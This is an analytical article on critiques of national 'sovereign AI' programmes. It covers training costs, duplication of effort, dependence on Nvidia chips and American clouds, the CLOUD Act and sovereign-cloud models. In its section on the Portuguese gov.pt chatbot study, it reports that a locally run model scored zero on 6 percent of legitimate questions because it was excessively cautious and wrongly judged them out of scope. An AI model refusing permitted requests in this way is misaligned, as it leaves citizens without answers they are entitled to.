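# Critiques of sovereign AI as costly, duplicative or illusory

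## What sovereign AI programmes are and who criticises them

Sovereign AI means AI infrastructure, models or data that a government backs to gain more control over the technology and rely less on foreign suppliers. Those suppliers are mostly American, with Chinese firms second. Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon keep an index of such programmes at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, they write that ninety percent of the computing power for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is in the United States and China. Other governments have responded with national supercomputers, models in national languages and public collections of text to train them on. Critics say that these programmes cost too much, that they duplicate what already exists, or that the independence they are meant to bring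 is an illusion.

Part of the dispute is over what "sovereign AI" means. *What Is Sovereign AI?*, Lee's explainer for the chip designer Nvidia, defines it as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), defines it more loosely, as a spectrum of strategies that raise a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. A country that rents American servers under strict local rules fails to meet Lee's definition but may do fairly well under the looser one. Critics who call a programme illusory therefore need to specify which kind of sovereignty it was meant to deliver.

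### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that a working AI service needs. The table lists them from the bottom up, and its last column follows Tanner and colleagues.

| Layer | What a government can buy or build | Where the strength lies now |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals, energy, water | It can stockpile minerals, add power stations and grid lines, and pick sites with enough water for cooling. | China for refining; Canada, the EU, the Nordic states and the United States for energy |
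| Chips | It can buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, or subsidise domestic design and factories. | The United States for design, Taiwan for advanced manufacture, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking equipment |
| Networks | It can lay fibre and undersea cables and pay for spare routes. | The United States, the EU, China, South Korea, Japan and Sweden |
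| Data centres and cloud | It can build a public supercomputer, back a domestic cloud company, or pay a foreign one to open a local site. | American companies, then Chinese ones |
| Data | It can digitise archives, record speech in local languages and release public records under clear licences. | The United States, China and India for volume; the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia for quality and governance |
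| Models | It can train a model or adapt somebody else's. | The United States and China |
| Applications | It can commission tools for tax offices, hospitals or schools. | Many countries, with the United States and China largest |

Full-stack sovereignty would mean domestic control of every row. The hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate sales at the cloud layer. They now offer sovereign clouds, services for which they promise local storage, local operation or legal protection from foreign access. Local storage alone is called data residency, and it does not determine who operates the machines.

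Most of the argument about waste concerns the model layer. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word fragment with the real one, and adjust the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. CNAS reports that A.X K1, which a consortium under SK Telecom built in a South Korean government programme, has 519 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion word fragments for some 73 days, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. It continues for as long as people use the model, so a country still needs computers after training ends.

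A.X K1 was trained from scratch, without a foreign base model. A cheaper method is fine-tuning, which takes a base model that someone else has trained and trains it further on a much smaller body of text, such as text in Thai or on local law. This method depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps it on company servers and gives customers access through an application programming interface (API), which the company can shut off. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer later decides, but the developer has no obligation to release the next version.

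### From a phrase to a budget line

The idea of sovereign AI is older than the phrase. China set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, and the EU later took up "digital sovereignty". Tanner and colleagues treat AI sovereignty as extending those claims to the whole stack. In *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, Jang (2025) examined all 485 news articles in the Nexis Uni database that contained "sovereign AI" up to April 2025. The earliest appeared on the British site WalesOnline on 22 February 2023.

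Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the phrase "sovereign AI" famous. Nvidia quotes him as telling a Paris conference by video in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024, he said, "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," according to BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024). Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account of the event, reports that he advised a hypothetical developing country to put its language and data into its own large language model: "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard." Nvidia has since changed that account's title from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" to "Every Country Needs AI".

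ICTworks' *Sovereign AI Is a Nvidia Sales Channel Using Development Language* says, "The vendor wrote the policy." Jang's dates count against the strong version of that claim, since the phrase appeared in the British press nine months before the Paris speech, although a news database can't show who coined it in conversation. Jang also found that Nvidia did a great deal to amplify the term while it turned towards governments as customers. CNAS's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024) notes that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had also urged India to set up national computing centres and shared datasets. Most likely, governments already had the worry, and vendors gave them a name for it and products to buy.

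Governments then set budgets for sovereign AI. By June 2025, when Huang toured London, Paris and Berlin, the EU was planning four "AI gigafactories" at a cost of $20 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s pitch for sovereign AI resonates with EU leaders* (2025). Singapore put roughly $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and Brazil's national plan provides for about 23 billion reais of investment through 2028. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which the American company Oracle operates, has a budget of $3.54 billion.

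The American government has also adopted the language of sovereign AI. Chavez observes in Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* that many countries want sovereignty as a hedge against the American stack, while the American government presents it as something that stack can deliver.

### What governments want from it

Tanner and colleagues find four motives for sovereign AI programmes. The first is security. Governments fear disruption, surveillance and being cut off. They have learned from American export controls that access can end, and a withdrawal of models in June 2026 was a recent example. Few would want an adversary's software running the power grid, and even putting military data in an ally's cloud raises questions.

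The economic motive is to avoid merely consuming foreign AI while the valuable industries and jobs are elsewhere. Language and culture are another motive. SEA-LION's makers wanted, in part, to avoid a "West Coast American bias", and Taiwan developed its TAIDE models partly as a counterweight to Chinese ones that must adhere to "core socialist" values. Some governments also want influence over international rules and think others will be more likely to listen to them if they have their own AI industry.

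These motives call for very different purchases. A fine-tuned foreign model may be enough for the cultural aim, but it does much less for a defence ministry worried about the supply of chips. Critics and defenders often argue about different aims, with one side judging a language project by the standards of a security project.

### How many programmes there are

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of these in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 launched in the preceding six months. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the new projects, up from 62 percent in the previous half-year. Of all the projects counted, 59 percent are infrastructure, 32 percent models and 9 percent data.

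Sovereign AI programmes began mostly in the richer countries of Europe, East Asia and the Gulf, but have since spread to poorer ones. In the first half of 2026, the Asia-Pacific added 16 projects and Europe added 13. India now has 11 in total, more than any other country. Ten countries, all lower- or middle-income, started their first projects, including Ghana, Nepal, Paraguay and Papua New Guinea. Most countries' efforts are still narrow. Forty percent of the countries back a single project, and only a handful, such as India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of computing, models and data.

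Investment is concentrated in far fewer countries than activity is. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent. Other countries have rarely disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars each.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects with a documented government commitment backed by resources, an explicit national purpose, and a substantive investment in computing, models or data, announced or active since December 2022. Where the budget is public, it must include at least $2 million of government money for infrastructure projects, or $250,000 for model and data projects. Computing hardware must be located in the country or its region. The index excludes the United States and China, purely private ventures, regulation without investment, and contracts that mainly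 buy off-the-shelf AI access.

The total includes announced projects that may never open. It counts a $4.2 million computing cluster at the University of Cape Town the same as the Abu Dhabi cloud, whose budget is more than 800 times as large. It also omits off-the-shelf purchases, which include some of the arrangements in which a foreign supplier keeps the most control.

### Three charges, and who brings them

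Critics who call a programme too costly mean that the country gets less from it than it pays. Those who call it duplicative mean that an existing model or data centre already does the same job. Those who call it illusory mean that a foreign company or state still holds the decisive control, and critics use the term "sovereignty washing" for selling such a service as sovereign. Any one of these criticisms can be true while the others are false.

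A ministry that puts a national crest on a chatbot and reaches the model through a foreign API spends very little and controls very little: cheap and illusory. China's drive to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's is the opposite case, enormously expensive and still behind the best American hardware, by Tanner and colleagues' account, but a real reduction in dependence. A from-scratch model that answers no better than a free download is duplicative, and its owner controls it all the same. (A reserve is a duplicate by design, so the second charge proves waste only if nobody will need the reserve.)

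In practice, these criticisms conflict. Taiwan built TAIDE on Meta's open-weight Llama models for $7.4 million, according to Lawfare, which mostly answers the complaint about cost but invites the one about dependence. Training a model from scratch would have made Taiwan less dependent but more open to criticism over cost. A critic who makes both complaints about the same programme should explain what the government should have done instead.

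Free traders such as Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, mostly object to duplication and fragmentation. In *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar argues that countries which localise infrastructure and duplicate capacity end up with scattered efforts, each weaker than a shared one. Omaar also rejects the milder policy of setting terms for foreign suppliers. Britain plans to favour computing facilities on British soil even over foreign services that are equally secure and capable. Omaar calls this protectionism because a server's location does not make it safe.

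Omaar also blames Washington, whose tariffs make sovereignty look like self-defence, and cites a British study in which firms worried about American trade policy and access to cloud services. This concession weakens the argument, because two services are not equally secure if a buyer has reason to fear losing access to one of them, however well they are engineered.

Tanner and colleagues are more sympathetic to the governments. They accept that security, economic value and linguistic inclusion are often legitimate aims, but warn of "duplicative or stranded public investment" when a state tries to localise everything. They consider full-stack sovereignty infeasible for almost any country because too many layers have choke points abroad. They recommend managed interdependence, in which a state accepts foreign suppliers but maps its dependence layer by layer, diversifies it, and limits it where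 substitutes exist.

Their report discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC donate to Brookings. The first four, Amazon through its cloud arm, also donate to CEPS. The report states that its findings "are not influenced by any donation". These companies would benefit if countries accepted foreign suppliers, so the report's recommendation needs more scrutiny than its diagnosis, which rests on facts about supply chains that anyone can check. Chavez, Chilukuri and Scanlon reach the same diagnosis, arguing that not even the United States controls every input.

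Critics of corporate power argue most sharply that sovereign AI is illusory. In *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe "sovereignty as a service", which companies sell as chips, cloud subscriptions and multilingual models. They compare it with the railways and ports that European firms built and ran in the colonies, and point out that a supplier of subscription software can switch it off remotely. Jang adds that press coverage of sovereign AI largely omitted such dependence. Yew and colleagues' argument that Nvidia could siphon language data from its government customers is conjecture, as they give no instance of it. The dependence on suppliers is better documented. Nvidia's chips are in 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

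In *The sovereignty trap*, an essay for the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), Konstantinos Komaitis and four co-authors fear that sovereign AI will make the state the sole judge of its citizens' rights and lend legitimacy to governments that want national models to repeat an official line. This worry is separate from the charges that such programmes are costly, duplicative or illusory, and for them a programme that avoided all three faults could be the most dangerous kind.

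## The argument that national models waste money

The argument that national models waste money starts with the fixed cost of training. A developer pays this cost before the model has any users, and it is the same whether the model goes on to serve two hundred thousand people or two hundred million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, found that hardware makes up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. Critics add that models go out of date quickly and that competitive replacements cost more each year. They also argue that a small country has few users to spread the cost across, and that many governments are paying for much the same work.

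### The price of keeping up

Epoch AI estimates that spending on large training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives the higher figure. To remain among the leaders in two years, a developer would have to increase its training budget nearly sixfold at the slower rate, or twelvefold at the faster one.

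In September 2023 a state could still come fairly close to matching the leading AI companies. Falcon-180B, built by a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, used about $10 million of computing, while OpenAI's GPT-4 had used $40 million six months earlier. By July 2025 the cost had reached $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's estimate, or fifty times as much as Falcon-180B.

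Estimates of the cost of training a frontier model in 2026 vary widely. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put a training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars and expect $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, relying partly on a consultancy's figures. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026, which cover only some models, and finds that the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Jeetu Patel, the president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, gave a much higher figure of $3 billion to $5 billion, but in a remark reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*) rather than in a study.

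Some of the gap may come from what each of them counts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs that produced released models took up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs, so Patel's figure is believable as a total but much too high for a single run.

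A government that budgets for one training run has therefore covered only the smaller part of the cost, unless it can learn from other people's experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to learn this way and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's spending fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it. MiniMax spent only $141 million on research computing in a year, and Z.ai $216 million. A medium-sized state could afford that much, though Singapore's roughly $52 million for SEA-LION is far less.

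The finished model then loses value fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks (standard tests, here in mathematics, science and games of skill) had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of five- to tenfold a year. Both studies concern the price of using models, not of training them, but that is the price a user faces when choosing between a national chatbot and a foreign one. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, so a ministry that spends a year on a model may finish it just as a better one becomes free to download.

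Training a model to a fixed level of capability also gets cheaper over time. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. Almost any determined state can therefore afford what they call "last year's model", but the model is less worth having because everyone else can build or download the same thing.

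### Few users to share the bill

Suppose a government pays $50 million for a model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost the same amount, so the figure is plausible. The table gives the cost per user per year, excluding inference.

| Illustrative programme | 200,000 users | 20 million users |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million model, replaced every year | $250 | $2.50 |
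| $50 million model, kept for two years | $125 | $1.25 |
| $5 million fine-tuned model, replaced every year | $25 | $0.25 |

Inference costs about the same per question in either country, so it does not narrow the hundredfold gap between the columns. Keeping the model in use for longer helps a little, but leaves people with an outdated one. The bottom row matters most, because a small country that fine-tunes a model pays about ten times as much per head as a large country pays for a from-scratch model, rather than a hundred times as much.

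Most model projects that disclose their base model are in that bottom row. CNAS finds that they adapt foreign open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the usual cost in single-digit millions of dollars per model. Taiwan's $7.4 million for TAIDE is typical. Critics who cite the price of training a frontier model therefore overstate what most of these projects cost.

The argument applies to more projects each year, though. The number of models trained from scratch in the CNAS index has roughly doubled annually, and these now make up about 40 percent of model projects, or around two dozen. At the illustrative $50 million each, two dozen would cost $1.2 billion, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. Many surely cost much less than $50 million. Still, the total gives some support to Omaar's complaint about scattered efforts, provided that two dozen governments could agree on what knowledge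 and languages a shared model should cover.

### What smaller models can do

About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to CNAS. South Korea's A.X K1, with 519 billion, is one of the exceptions. By comparison, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. CNAS judges that all of the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier.

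Parameter count is only a rough guide to that lag because it doesn't reflect how much training a model received. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and the Emirati Falcon-180B are nearly the same size, but Falcon's developers used about twelve times as much computation to train it, according to Epoch AI. Many of the largest models also use only a fraction of their parameters to process each word fragment. For a narrow task, a small model may be enough.

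The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model Switzerland built from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does so better than Meta's Llama Scout. This is a real use, and a better one than most national chatbots have. But CNAS gives no scores and doesn't say whether the canton also fine-tuned Llama Scout. If it didn't, the result supports fine-tuning but is little evidence that Switzerland needed its own base model. Llama Scout is also open-weight, so the canton could have run it in-house and kept the documents just as confidential.

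In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tried to match the chatbot on gov.pt, the Portuguese government's portal. A large technology company supplies that chatbot, which covers more than 2,300 public services. The researchers built their own chatbot on Gervásio, a family of models fine-tuned from Llama for Portuguese, and ran it on their own machines. Both chatbots use retrieval, in which software searches the portal for pages relevant to a question and passes them to the model, so the model doesn't need to have memorized the rules on, say, housing applications.

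The team wrote 146 questions with reference answers, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to draft a wordier version of each, for 292 in all. Most were about real services, but a few were requests the chatbot should decline, such as one for a refund for a tarot reading. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how closely its meaning matched the reference. A separate test used 61 requests that a government chatbot should turn down, such as diagnosing depression.

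| System | Direct questions (0–5) | Wordy questions (0–5) | Improper requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The top two systems performed about equally well. The result warrants some suspicion because the team tested its own model, and the judge was the Llama model from which Gervásio 70B was derived, so it may favour answers phrased like its own. However, it scored plain Llama below Gervásio, so favouritism is unlikely to explain everything. The local system's worst fault was excessive caution. It scored zero on 6 percent of the legitimate questions because it misclassified them as outside its subject.

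Retrieval raised the score more than Portuguese training did. On direct questions, it added 0.61 points to Gervásio 70B, while fine-tuning had added 0.24 to Llama. Branco and colleagues did not test plain Llama with retrieval, which was the cheapest plausible alternative. It might have done nearly as well, in which case even the fine-tuning would have been an unnecessary expense.

"Viable" is fair for this task, but "affordable" is harder to judge because Branco and colleagues give no cost in money. They ran the system on ten Nvidia chips. When 100 people used the 70-billion-parameter version at once, the median wait for 100 word fragments (a short paragraph) was 23 seconds. With 500 people, it was a minute. The 8-billion-parameter version served 100 people in about a second, but its answers were much worse. As the team points out, a government can shorten the wait by buying more chips. It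 would then have to include the cost of those chips in the comparison with the commercial service.

### Who uses them

A good model can still waste money if few people use it. Critics often cite Egune AI, a Mongolian company that had about 20,000 daily users when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. The comparison comes from a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished. Judging by the ChatGPT figure, the column probably dates from late summer 2025, and both numbers are now out of date.

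Egune's founder, Badral Sanlig, said the company's first model, from 2023, wrote Mongolian poetry very well, "but its general knowledge was almost zero." A later model had 70 billion parameters and fewer gaps in its knowledge. The company had won some local customers, including Mongolia's second-largest commercial bank, but was still looking for a way to make a profit.

The comparison with ChatGPT is partly unfair because Mongolia has only about 3.5 million people. Egune's 20,000 daily users equal roughly one person in 175, while ChatGPT's weekly figure was about one person in twelve worldwide. Egune was still well behind on that measure, but not by the factor of 35,000 between the raw user counts. The columnist also mentions no government funding, so the example shows how small the market for a small-language model is, but provides very little evidence of wasted public money.

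The warning from Tanner and colleagues about stranded investment does concern public money. A stranded asset loses its value before its owner has recovered the cost. AI hardware could easily become one, because the computing performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI. If a government buys a cluster and leaves it idle for that long, it could have bought the same performance for half the price by waiting. Leaving the cluster idle also saves little, because most of the spending is up front. For a one-gigawatt data centre, which is far larger than most national projects, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives up-front spending of $38 billion and running costs of $0.9 billion a year.

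CNAS notes that some of the one-off national projects are not yet operating. This is a warning sign, though every project has a period before it starts operating. To show that money was wasted, an auditor would need the share of chip-hours in use, the number of people who still use a model a year after launch, and some idea of what they would have used otherwise. A critic without those figures can argue that money will be wasted but has not measured the waste.

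### What else the money could buy

Even a widely used national model may waste money if spending it on something else would have done more good. South Korea had five companies compete to build a leading model. The Bloomberg columnist called the contest a gamble with a "largely symbolic payoff" and recommended tools for hospitals, banks and public services instead. On this view, the countries that gain most from a new technology are the ones that put it to use, wherever it was invented.

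Woodward and Rogoyski, who write as cyber security specialists, agree that a state starting from little would, by building a frontier model, divert scarce money from investments with far higher returns for its security. By their rough estimates, testing models independently and training people to run them would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The illustrative $50 million could therefore pay for a year or more of that work, or for about ten fine-tuned models.

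Local data is the most obvious neglected alternative. Foreign companies can supply chips and models, but they are unlikely to digitise a small country's court records or record its dialects. Yet data projects made up only 5 percent of the new projects CNAS found in the first half of 2026, and only one in five governments it tracks backs a project with an explicit data component. The Portuguese results also suggest that local data is valuable, since the largest improvement came from giving the model the right pages to read.

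The weak point of the opportunity-cost case is its assumption that the money would go to a better use. A finance minister who cancels a national model may simply keep the money. A model project also provides some of what critics would rather fund. If a national programme spends as large a share on research staff as frontier developers do, and hires at home, a good part of its budget pays for experience that will still be useful when the model is obsolete. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the know-how of the leading laboratories is something "which money alone does not buy", and repeating known work is one way to acquire it. But if a country trains engineers on a second-rate model and then has no interesting work to offer them, they may leave, and the country will have paid to train another laboratory's staff.

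Whether national models duplicate other work depends on who else would do it. South Korea is backing a model for shipbuilding and Taiwan one for finance, and Catalonia started a regional language model in 2023. A general chatbot from abroad is not an obvious substitute for any of these. "Nobody helps us, because our market is too small," Sanlig said of Mongolian. A small market makes the cost per user high, but it is also a reason to doubt that a foreign company will do the job properly.

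That is a strong argument for paying to train a model in the language, but a weaker one for paying to build the rest of the model. Fine-tuning improved Llama's Portuguese answers only modestly, but Portuguese has plenty of text online, so the gain for Mongolian may well be larger. Egune's first model lacked general knowledge, which a team gets for free when it starts from someone else's open weights.

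## The argument that dependence remains under a national label

A programme can be worth its cost and still leave decisive control abroad. Critics check for this by asking which foreign company or state can stop the system, read its data or refuse the next upgrade. A cloud company can stop a service in an afternoon, while a refusal to sell new chips may do little harm for a year or two. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports foreign fears of an American "kill switch" over models. The withdrawal of models in June 2026 gave some support to those fears.

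*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the fullest survey of what companies sell under the sovereign label. It covers Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, along with many smaller firms, and concludes that the big companies' products give governments more control over some things but often rearrange their dependence without ending it. The finding is more believable because it contradicts the marketing of HAI's own donors, which include all five of the named companies except OpenAI.

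### Chips

Nvidia's share of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index has fallen from 52 percent in the first edition (April 2026) to 45 percent in the current one. CNAS found that the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent over the same period. This could mean that governments are diversifying or that they are disclosing less. The entries for a planned Spanish supercomputer and the Cape Town cluster, for example, don't list a chip supplier, so Nvidia's actual share is at least 45 percent.

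India's AI programme is large but still depends heavily on foreign hardware. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI scheme, had 38,000 GPUs by early 2026, all supplied by American firms.

Once chips are installed in a country's own building, the supplier has little say over their daily use, but it and the US government still have power over the country's next order. Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls on Nvidia chips made Kazakhstan wait much longer than planned for its first supercomputer.

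A new American rule, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. Anywhere in the world, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers later resale and changes of use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such companies from renting access to chips they are not allowed to buy.

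The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the American commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on. But qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Chips for a Brazilian public supercomputer would therefore need a licence, while chips for an American cloud company building in Brazil might not. Washington may well grant most applications, but the rule still makes it easier for these countries to rent from an American company than to own the machines, which is the opposite of what a sovereign AI programme is meant to achieve.

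Nvidia promoted the idea of sovereign AI and earns a lot from it. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that sovereign AI brings in roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and a forecast of $200 billion in the coming years. By June 2026 they had found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", data centres that it designs as a complete package of chips, networking and software. A customer who later wants to switch to AMD or Intel has to rewrite a lot of code.

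Software can add to the cost. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, point to NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building models. Anyone can download it, but using it in a working service requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that price, licences for 1,000 GPUs would cost $4.5 million a year, slightly more than the budget of the Cape Town cluster. A government can avoid the fee by choosing other software, if its engineers know how to use it. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and they have presumably learned Nvidia's tools first.

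### Models

CNAS finds that three-fifths of the foreign base models in national projects are American. Of about 63 model projects, 25 disclose a base, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but have now reached six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

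These figures make the governments seem more dependent than they are. A Thai ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't give Alibaba access to its documents. If Alibaba stopped releasing new versions, the ministry could fine-tune a French or American model instead. The governments still depend on foreign developers, but that dependence is fairly limited as long as several companies keep publishing good open-weight models.

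A base model's origin matters more for what the model has learned. Yew and colleagues recount that GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. This contradicted the South Korean government's position and prompted Korean efforts to build models of their own. (Whether a government should want a model that repeats its position is another matter.)

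Renting a closed model leaves far more control with the supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 partnerships under way in the OpenAI for Countries programme by June 2026. Governments get versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages, and some also get a local data centre to run them in. But governments can't inspect or modify the underlying model, and OpenAI can change its plans, as it did when it shelved its Stargate data centre project in Britain.

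### Clouds and the reach of American law

Arguments about sovereign clouds often confuse where data is stored with who runs the machines and which laws those people must obey. A server in Paris can be run by engineers in Seattle and owned by a company subject to American court orders. Data residency determines only where the data is stored. Operational control depends on who holds the administrators' passwords and installs the updates, while legal jurisdiction depends mostly on who owns or controls the operator.

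Chavez (2026) explains in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. Moving the data to Paris therefore doesn't put it out of reach. If the customer encrypts the data and keeps the only key, the provider can hand over little of use, but the authorities can still issue the order. Encryption also offers weaker protection when the provider's machines must read a document to summarise it or answer questions about it.

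On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without explicit authorisation. Carniaux, who was under oath, answered, "No, I cannot guarantee that," according to it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that he and a colleague added that Microsoft would challenge a US government demand for European data.

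Microsoft gave a fuller defence a year later, also under oath, to an inquiry by the lower house. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, as saying that the CLOUD Act permits no mass or automatic access, and that a judge must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a serious crime under American jurisdiction. De Bilbao added that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, and that the EU had adopted its own rules in 2023 for ordering cloud companies to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

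Her testimony is compatible with Carniaux's. Disclosure is possible, but Microsoft says it has not happened to a French public body. That is probably enough reassurance for a town hall storing parking records, but a defence ministry has to plan for what an ally could do. Critics also cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a separate American law written for spying rather than criminal cases.

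The best-known dispute over stopping a service concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 over his investigation of Israel. According to *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South* (Sukumar, 2025), Microsoft then restricted his access to his email, and the news caused an uproar in the Netherlands. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could restrict one official's email while continuing to serve the court. But if American sanctions can lead to the chief prosecutor losing access to his email, the court has good reason to worry about the rest of its systems.

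European law, as well as American law, can lead an American provider to cut off a foreign customer. In July 2025 Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, announced that Microsoft had cut off the company's access to its own data. Sukumar notes that Microsoft was reportedly complying with EU sanctions.

### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

Meinhardt and colleagues sort the hyperscalers' sovereign clouds into three types. The table shows what each leaves in foreign hands.

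| Type | Who runs it | What stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud with added controls, such as Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The American company | Ownership, operation, upgrades and exposure to American law, though customers can hold their own encryption keys |
| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS or Bleu in France | A local company, using Google's or Microsoft's technology | New software, security fixes and chips |
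| Disconnected cloud, such as Google Distributed Cloud | Security-cleared local staff, on a site cut off from the company's global network | New software, security fixes and chips |

Microsoft and AWS promise to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably treat the promise as an admission that such an order could come.

The French partner-run clouds go much further. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, and a Google executive testified at the 2026 hearing that Google has only an observer's seat, with no vote or veto. S3NS has held SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud security qualification, since December 2025, though it doesn't yet cover ready-made software such as office suites. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, and de Bilbao testified that Microsoft owns no shares in it and has no operational control. If the US government banned the supply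 of updates to France, S3NS and Bleu could keep running for a while, but their software would age and attackers would gradually find its vulnerabilities.

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is harder to classify. Its infrastructure is separate from the rest of AWS and is operated only by staff living in the EU, but AWS owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this arrangement gives narrower legal protection than a locally owned cloud.

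Some of the clouds described as disconnected may also not be fully disconnected. All these arrangements cost more and are harder to run than an ordinary cloud.

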